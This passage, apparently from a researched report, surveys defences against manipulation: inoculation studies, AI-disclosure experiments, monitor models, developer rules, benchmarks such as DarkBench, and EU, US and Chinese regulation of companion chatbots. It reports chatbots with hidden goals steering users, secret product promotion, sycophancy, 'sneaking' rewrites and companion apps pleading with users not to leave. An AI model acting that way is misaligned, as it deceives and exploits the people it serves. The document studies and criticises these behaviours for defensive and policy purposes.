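The other two protections, reinforced self-affirmation and a mindfulness exercise, made no difference. In the first, people wrote down their greatest achievements and were then praised for their memory. In the second, they sorted photographs by several categories of their own. The failure of self-affirmation was surprising, because Szpitalak and Polczyk had found the procedure more effective than a warning against misinformation. Kękuś, Chylińska and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforced self-affirmation as a method for reducing eyewitness memory conformity* that self-affirmation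 also failed to stop pairs of witnesses from influencing each other.

Warnings can have side effects. In a 2004 experiment by Bain and colleagues, a warning made people change fewer answers when the interviewer was abrupt but more when the interviewer was friendly. Warning people about misinformation when there is none can also worsen their memory for accurate details.

### Practising on weak examples

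Inoculation adds practice to a warning. William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines: exposure to a weakened argument should help people build defences against a stronger one. van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Traberg (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation*, trace it to the idea of a "vaccine for brainwash". Someone preparing a friend for misleading advertisements about sleep remedies might do it like this:

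1. *Warn.* Tell the friend that sellers will try to mislead her with experts who aren't experts.
2. *Show a weakened example.* Give her a crude advertisement in which "Dr Bob", who has a doctorate in music, recommends a pill.
3. *Practise refuting it.* Ask her what is wrong with it, so that she learns to check what an expert is an expert in.

*When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes inoculation against a particular false claim from inoculation against a technique. Technique-based inoculation has the advantage that nobody has to predict the next false claim. In the online game Bad News, players take the role of a misinformation producer and learn the tricks by using them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 90-second videos in YouTube's advertising slots showed about 5.4 million users weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and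 scapegoating.

Psychological inoculation has small benefits. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, estimates that it improves people's ability to tell credible from misleading content by 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen inoculated person would score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect on people's intention to share misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy helped with only one of four kinds of statement, false claims in favour of delaying climate action, and the improvement was 0.11 standard deviations.

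In *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found that an inoculation game helped people resist misinformation from outlets they favoured politically. However, people who already distrust the institution offering the inoculation may dismiss it or even react against it, according to *When Truth Misleads*.

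Researchers have mostly shown these benefits straight after the lesson. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that boosters aimed at memory made the protection last longer. This suggests that the protection fades partly because people forget what they learned, so a single video is unlikely to protect anyone for years.

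### Judgement or suspicion?

The main criticism of inoculation is that it makes people distrust everything. Suppose someone sees ten true and ten false headlines, and believes seven of the true ones and four of the false. After playing an inoculation game, she believes only two of the false ones. If she still believes seven of the true ones, she has become better at telling true headlines from false ones. If she now believes only five, she has just become more suspicious of headlines in general. A study that tested only false headlines would record the same success in both cases.

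Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five experiments on inoculation games and found that the games made players more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* supports this finding. In it, four research teams repeated an early experiment with more true tweets than the original had used. Playing the game reduced belief in false tweets, but reduced belief in true ones by as much or nearly as much.

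Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) responded to this criticism in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Games and videos both made people better at telling misinformation from reliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal. It does answer the criticism of inoculation in general, although one of its authors, Sander van der Linden, helped develop the games. But an average over 33 experiments could still include one game that mostly makes people more suspicious, so the four replications remain evidence against Bad News as those teams tested it. Better training may fix this, since Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024) report in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified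 inoculation interventions* that adding feedback makes the games more effective.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to prevent suspicion directly. They taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies found in fact-checked claims and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. In their experiment with 749 American adults, belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the training. The average gain in discernment was 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, too small to rule out chance. On unfamiliar claims the gain was 0.42 points, which was just statistically significant.

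It isn't clear how much people used the lesson. Participants explained every rating in writing, and those with the full training named a taught strategy in 4.1% of their explanations of false claims, compared with 1.3% for people with no training. Guo and colleagues note that trained participants did this three times as often, but it was still rare.

### Labels and stated aims

Chatbots can mislead people by selecting which true facts to present, so recognising a falsehood may not help. With disclosure, people instead learn something about the source. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI.

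Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do very little by itself to help them resist it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. It moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ reliably among the three groups.

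In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included its aim, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

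The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group said they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The instructions gave people new information, and those who read them also reported arguing back more, which suggests that disclosure can restore some deliberation. But the experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and learning that a chatbot has been instructed to deceive you is a stronger warning than learning that it has a point of view.

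A general warning may be enough to help people resist persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants talked with a model that argued against their views, or in a random direction if their views were near the middle. Before the conversation, some read that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. Warnings reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take had no detectable additional effect.

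The absolute reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, which is less impressive than the percentage. But some of the change without a warning wasn't persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. If the warning didn't affect that tendency, it removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

Warned participants did not become reliably less trusting of AI in general. That is encouraging, but neither this experiment nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's included a chatbot trying to give balanced advice. Warned participants may also have discounted good arguments as readily as bad ones. Varying the strength of the arguments would test this, because strong ones should still persuade people who were thinking harder.

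### Why awareness may not be enough

Disclosure worked much less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly picked one fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When people used an ordinary search page that put these books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot told to promote them. When the researchers also warned people about the chatbot's promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one.

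The drop of 5.7 points could be due to chance. A drop of about 20 points would have halved the chatbot's effect, but the data make protection that strong very unlikely. Perhaps shoppers had less reason to resist, since a sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other. After the researchers revealed everything, most shoppers who had preferred their book to a dollar still kept it.

Awareness undoes an influence that depends on a false belief about the source. Other influences leave something behind:

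- *A reason may still be good.* This may be why warnings about biased writing assistants failed.
- *Knowing that a source is selective doesn't reveal what it left out.* The user has to find the missing arguments somewhere else.
- *The awkwardness remains.* People who said a second goodbye to a companion chatbot knew that they wanted to leave.
- *A familiar statement still feels familiar.* This is true even for people who know about the effect of repetition.

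### Interrupting the conversation

Software can warn people when something suspicious happens, as an alternative to teaching them beforehand. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that watches a conversation and reports manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them.

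Without help, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Alerts during the conversation lowered this to 53.7%. When the alerts also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from the rate with no help or with alerts alone. A briefing beforehand had no reliable effect. This is discouraging for inoculation against chatbots, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

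The alerts changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation, so people may simply have followed the alerts over the chatbot. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time and complied 77% of the time. They flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings more often (14%) but still complied 73% of the time.

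Another design makes people answer before they see what the AI recommends. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review experiments in which this sort of forced pause reduced reliance on wrong advice in single decisions, more dependably than explanations did. But three versions of it failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Explanations can make people accept more wrong answers, and they tend to help only when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem.

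Answering first should help with questions that people can work out, such as the price of the ball in Shaw and Nave's puzzle. It helps less when someone knows nothing about housing policy and has no answer to defend. That person needs to see the opposing case, which includes what a one-sided chatbot omits. Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI have proposed a similar method, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Showing ordinary users the opposing case is a plausible remedy for selective facts, but there is much less direct evidence for it than for warning them.

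### A second opinion, a delay and a rule

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI model could help people resist manipulation. In the study, 120 participants made decisions about hiring, investments, business strategy and access to computer files while talking with an AI agent that might have a hidden goal. For some participants, a second language model, the warden, monitored the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected possible manipulation. Agents with hidden goals achieved them 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden ran on a weaker model than the agent it monitored.

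This experiment also tested honest agents, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points, so the warden interfered with good advice too, but much less than with bad. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest agent's interest in the best average return as a sign of manipulation. The experiment doesn't show that users reasoned better, since they may have just trusted the warden, and a dishonest warden could use that trust to manipulate them.

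Some evidence suggests that consulting another person helps too. In 2019 Clelia Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues found that people who answered Gudjonsson's questions in pairs accepted fewer misleading suggestions than people working alone, but changed their answers just as much after criticism. For someone attached to a companion chatbot, a friend who doesn't share the attachment may be the most useful adviser, but none of these experiments tested that.

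Delay should help when pressure depends on the moment, such as when someone is standing there waiting for an answer. The weak evidence on the door-in-the-face technique fits this, since the technique had a smaller effect on whether people carried out a request than on whether they agreed to it. But delay is a poor defence against the foot-in-the-door technique. Residents in Freedman and Fraser's study accepted the ugly sign two weeks after agreeing to the small one.

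A rule fixed in advance may work better against pressure that builds in small steps. A volunteer in Milgram's laboratory who had resolved to stop at the learner's first protest would not have had to decide, at each switch, whether another 15 volts made any difference. Someone might decide in the afternoon to close a companion app at eleven that night, whatever messages it sends. The evidence is indirect, mainly the finding that people who commit to an answer before hearing a group's answers tend to keep it. A persuader can also argue for an exception to the rule, and sometimes the exception will be justified.

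The table compares these protections by the kind of influence they address.

| Mechanism | Protection | Strength of evidence | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group pressure | A dissenter, private answers, deciding first | Strong for dissent and deciding first, in laboratories | Can make people ignore a group that is right |
| Faked agreement | Checking whether sources are independent | Sound in theory, little tested | Liars can invent separate sources |
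| Leading questions | A warning or milder questions | Moderate | Warnings fail when a suggestion feels like a memory |
| Misleading claims | Inoculation | Many experiments, small benefit | Fades, and some versions breed distrust |
| One-sided AI arguments | Disclosing the aim | Two large experiments, effect roughly halved | An AI label alone does nothing detectable |
| One-sided AI arguments | Seeing the opposing case | Plausible, little direct evidence | Takes time and a fair opponent |
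| Hidden steering by a chatbot | Live alerts or a second adviser | Two small experiments, sizable benefit | False alarms, and trust in the adviser |
| Unchecked AI answers | Answering first | Mixed | Little use to people with no answer of their own |
| Emotional and step-by-step pressure | Delay or a rule fixed in advance | Indirect | A small first request can still work two weeks later |

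## Limits set by developers and by law

A warning or a bedtime rule relies on users to protect themselves. Developers can act earlier by changing what a chatbot does, and governments can penalise companies whose systems manipulate people. But both need a definition of manipulation that an inspector can apply, and philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

### Published rules for chatbots

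OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions forbid a model from steering users towards its own agenda. This includes psychological manipulation and hiding or selectively emphasising relevant facts. They also instruct models not to flatter users, and a revision in October 2025 added that models should support people's ties to others instead of encouraging emotional reliance on the AI.

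Anthropic published its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. The constitution allows the company's model, Claude, to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Under its test for manipulation, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset when they found out. This is close to asking whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. The test should catch a hidden sponsor or an invented trial, but it is less useful against open pressure, such as an AI companion begging someone to stay, because nothing is hidden.

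Anthropic's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can still write a one-sided essay on housing policy for a student. A political campaign can request the same essay and send it to a million voters. To stop the campaign, a developer needs usage rules and a way to detect who breaks them.

A written rule also describes only what the developer wants, so researchers test whether models follow it. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, in August 2025 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost always tried to persuade when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or controversial positions, but did so less often on plainly harmful topics. In a later retest, the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. These tests don't measure whether the attempts would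 convince anyone.

### Training against flattery

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with real users looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It has since added one, and said it would treat such problems as a reason to delay a release.

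Developers can also train models against sycophancy. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google built training examples in which a user states an opinion and then asks whether a claim is true. The right answer is the same whatever the user thinks, so the model learns to ignore the opinion. This reduced sycophancy in their models, but the training needs questions with known answers, and there may be no known answer to which of two quarrelling sisters is right. For a case like that, a developer could describe the quarrel to the model twice, once from each sister's side, and check whether it agrees with both, which would reveal inconsistency without anyone having to decide who was right.

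### Counting bad behaviour

DarkBench, a benchmark that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, tests chatbots for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that get people to do things they didn't intend. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to befriend the chatbot, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while supposedly rephrasing it. Other language models were used to classify the replies. Across the 14 models tested, dark patterns were flagged in 48% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

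Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Cheng and colleagues found that models cleared about half of the people whom Reddit users had blamed, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 13%, because the two studies asked models different questions and counted different things as sycophantic. A developer could make the same chatbot look fairly honest or fairly servile by reporting only one of these figures.

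Akbulut and colleagues argue that no benchmark of this kind can measure successful manipulation, because success requires a person who changes their mind. Simulated users don't solve the problem unless they react as real people would. Counting cues is still useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same instructions, for example to catch an update that made the model worse. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, the count also measures something bad in itself.

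But a low count doesn't prove that a model is safe. A chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which true facts to mention, without using any of the cues on the list. And if testers find no manipulative replies in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 in every million conversations. The test conversations are also probably short and with people new to the chatbot, whereas the people most at risk may have used the same companion for months.

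A high count of cues is also ambiguous, because DeepMind's experiments showed no consistent link between the number of cues and the amount of influence. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore favours measuring both.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a formal threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, as part of its system for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. But in April of that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks and said it would handle the problem through the Model Spec and its usage policies.

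Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The framework does not quantify "substantially" or "severe", and it describes the threshold as exploratory.

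Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied its framework to the model. In a study of 610 people in Britain, similar in design to its later policy experiments, the company compared printed cards with a model instructed to persuade people and given manipulative techniques it could use. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, with no reliable difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the framework's threshold or come near the lower level that triggers a closer review.

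The text of the report doesn't specify that lower level, so outsiders can't judge what "near" means. The study would also often have missed a difference between the models of less than ten percentage points, even if all 421 people in the chatbot condition had talked to each model. An outside group also tested Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This test helps show whether the model would assist a propagandist, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the propaganda would be.

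Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the threshold, but it would first have to add safeguards (training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, verifying users), write a formal case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval. When judging that risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker protections, since releasing another would then add little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer follows it, none of them has to hold back.

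The threshold also covers only misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit the model's abilities. It would not cover a developer whose own companion app pleads with users to stay online, or small harms to many people unless they added up to something severe.

### Later models

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, including a section on testing by outside groups. In its summary, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it could not rule out that the model was approaching three thresholds, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and stealth. The absence of manipulation from that list suggests that Google DeepMind did not think Argon was close to the manipulation threshold, although an omission from a summary is weaker evidence than a stated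 result.

thezvi also complains that the report compares Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always wins, and calls sycophancy the clearest case. A developer that marks its own work can choose a flattering comparison without reporting a single false number.

Other companies have begun to test for the same risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But each company uses its own tests and thresholds, so two models that pass may still differ a good deal.

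### The European ban, element by element

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and AI that exploits vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). The European Commission published guidelines on both bans that month, but they aren't binding, and the courts will ultimately decide how to interpret the law.

Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye with a plea such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A 24-year-old man who lives alone pays for the app and stays up talking to it most nights for six months. He often oversleeps and eventually loses his job. A regulator would have to prove every element of the ban to show that the app broke Article 5(1)(a).

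To fall under the Act's ban, the app must first use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, which have little effect on people. The man can read the pleas, so they aren't subliminal. They could still be purposefully manipulative, a phrase the Act doesn't define. The guidelines apply it to techniques that aim to undermine a person's autonomy, and say that a system can qualify even if it learned the technique in training without anyone at the company intending it. The Act's preamble adds that people may be aware of a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it. The pleas would probably meet this element.

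They must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting his behaviour by "appreciably impairing" his ability to make an informed decision, so that he makes a decision he otherwise would not have made. The wording comes from EU consumer law and doesn't fit emotional pressure well. The man knows what time it is and when he has to get up, so he may be well informed and still feel unable to leave. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, this plea kept people in the chat only about 26 seconds longer than a plain farewell did.

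The company may have much better evidence, because app developers routinely test features by switching them off for a random group of users. If users who don't see the pleas go to bed an hour earlier, a regulator would have a strong argument that the pleas distort behaviour, and the company could hardly claim that it didn't know.

Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The preamble includes harms that build up over time, so six months of lost sleep could count along with the job, though one late night would not.

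Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability in a way that materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It is easier to apply in one way, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. But the vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The user's age would qualify if he were 13, and severe, lasting depression might count as a disability. Loneliness isn't on the list, although it is probably why the pleas work.

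On these facts, the case under Article 5(1)(a) seems arguable but hard to win without the company's data. Ordinary consumer law might be more useful, because the regulator would not have to prove significant harm. It bans unfair commercial practices that are likely to change a consumer's decisions, including, according to the Commission, the decision to keep using a service.

### The Code of Practice

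The Act also places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, regardless of who builds the final product. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code requires them to always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

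The code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Including persuasion as such matters because the most persuasive chatbots in experiments relied on factual claims, not emotional tricks. Article 5 bans particular practices, whereas the code requires developers to assess the risk from their models and keep it acceptable. But the code would do little for the man with the companion app, who is neither a large population nor an important decision-maker.

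### Enforcement so far

National authorities can fine a company that breaks either ban in Article 5 up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They have had this power since August 2025, but none seems to have announced a fine for manipulation. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

Regulators have had more success with older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, mainly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and did not check their ages properly. The authority didn't have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots, but this was an inquiry, not a finding that they had broken the law.

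### Laws for companion chatbots

New York, California and China have made rules specifically for chatbots that simulate a relationship. The Chinese column in the table describes the December 2025 draft, but the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 (final rules) |
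| Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and at least every three hours | If a reasonable person might think it human, and always for known minors | On first use and when signs of dependence appear |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every three hours, for known minors | After two hours of continuous use |
| Risk of suicide | Plan for detecting it and referring users to crisis services | Published plan for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation |
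| Pressure to stay | No specific rule | No specific rule | Provider may not obstruct a user who wants to leave |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Government regulators |

The American laws rely mainly on notices and emergency plans. An emergency plan may save a life, but a notice seems unlikely to reduce a chatbot's influence much, since experiments found that telling people they are talking to an AI makes little difference. A reminder every three hours would come too late to interrupt a plea that works in under a minute. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted techniques that encourage people to keep chatting, including rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that part before passing it.

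The Chinese draft comes much closer to banning manipulation. It forbids emotional manipulation and bars providers from designing services to make users emotionally dependent or to replace human contact. Providers must also stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. If the final rules kept that clause, an app whose character grabs a departing user by the arm would be breaking it, even if nobody suffered significant harm. But the draft also requires providers to watch for signs of distress and dependence, which means analysing intimate conversations, and it bans content that threatens national security or spreads rumours. The rules can therefore help the state control what companion apps talk about, as well as protect users from manipulation.

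### Objections and replies

Critics say that words like "appreciably" and "significant" give companies too little guidance. This vagueness might lead a cautious developer to remove harmless warmth and a reckless one to bet that no court will rule against it. Defenders of the European ban can reply that consumer law has used similar language for two decades and that courts have clarified it case by case. A precise list of forbidden techniques would also be easy to evade, since software can be changed to keep users engaged in new ways faster than a legislature can ban them. This reply is fair, but it depends on court rulings, and courts have had hardly any cases under the ban so far.

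Causation is harder to prove. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 young adults lose a job in a given year because of poor sleep, compared with 3 in 1,000 among otherwise similar people who use the app heavily. The app would then be responsible for one in three of these job losses among its heavy users. None of them could show that the app more likely than not caused their job loss, so each might lose in court. Yet if the app had a million heavy users, it would have caused about 1,000 of them to lose their jobs.

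A law that lets regulators act on likely harm to a group can deal with this better than one like California's, which relies on individual lawsuits. But someone still has to measure the difference between users and non-users. As Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment, so the evidence has to come from ordinary users, and the companies hold most of it. Requiring companies to share the results of their own feature tests with regulators would probably help more than refining the definition of manipulation.

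In the United States, companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. A ban on pleading or flattery would restrict what a chatbot may express, and courts are suspicious of such restrictions. They are more tolerant of laws requiring factual notices, which may partly explain why American states chose notices. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. A legislature could avoid some of the problem by regulating design, for example by requiring a button that ends the conversation immediately, with no reply from the chatbot.

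Laws built around decisions and injuries are also hard to apply to harm that builds up slowly. A user who grows a little more certain each week that his sister is cruel may never make a decision that a court could examine. The preamble to the AI Act recognises cumulative harm, but to detect it, researchers would have to follow people for months and compare them with others who used a less flattering version of the same chatbot. Developers could run that comparison now, since they already choose which version each user gets.
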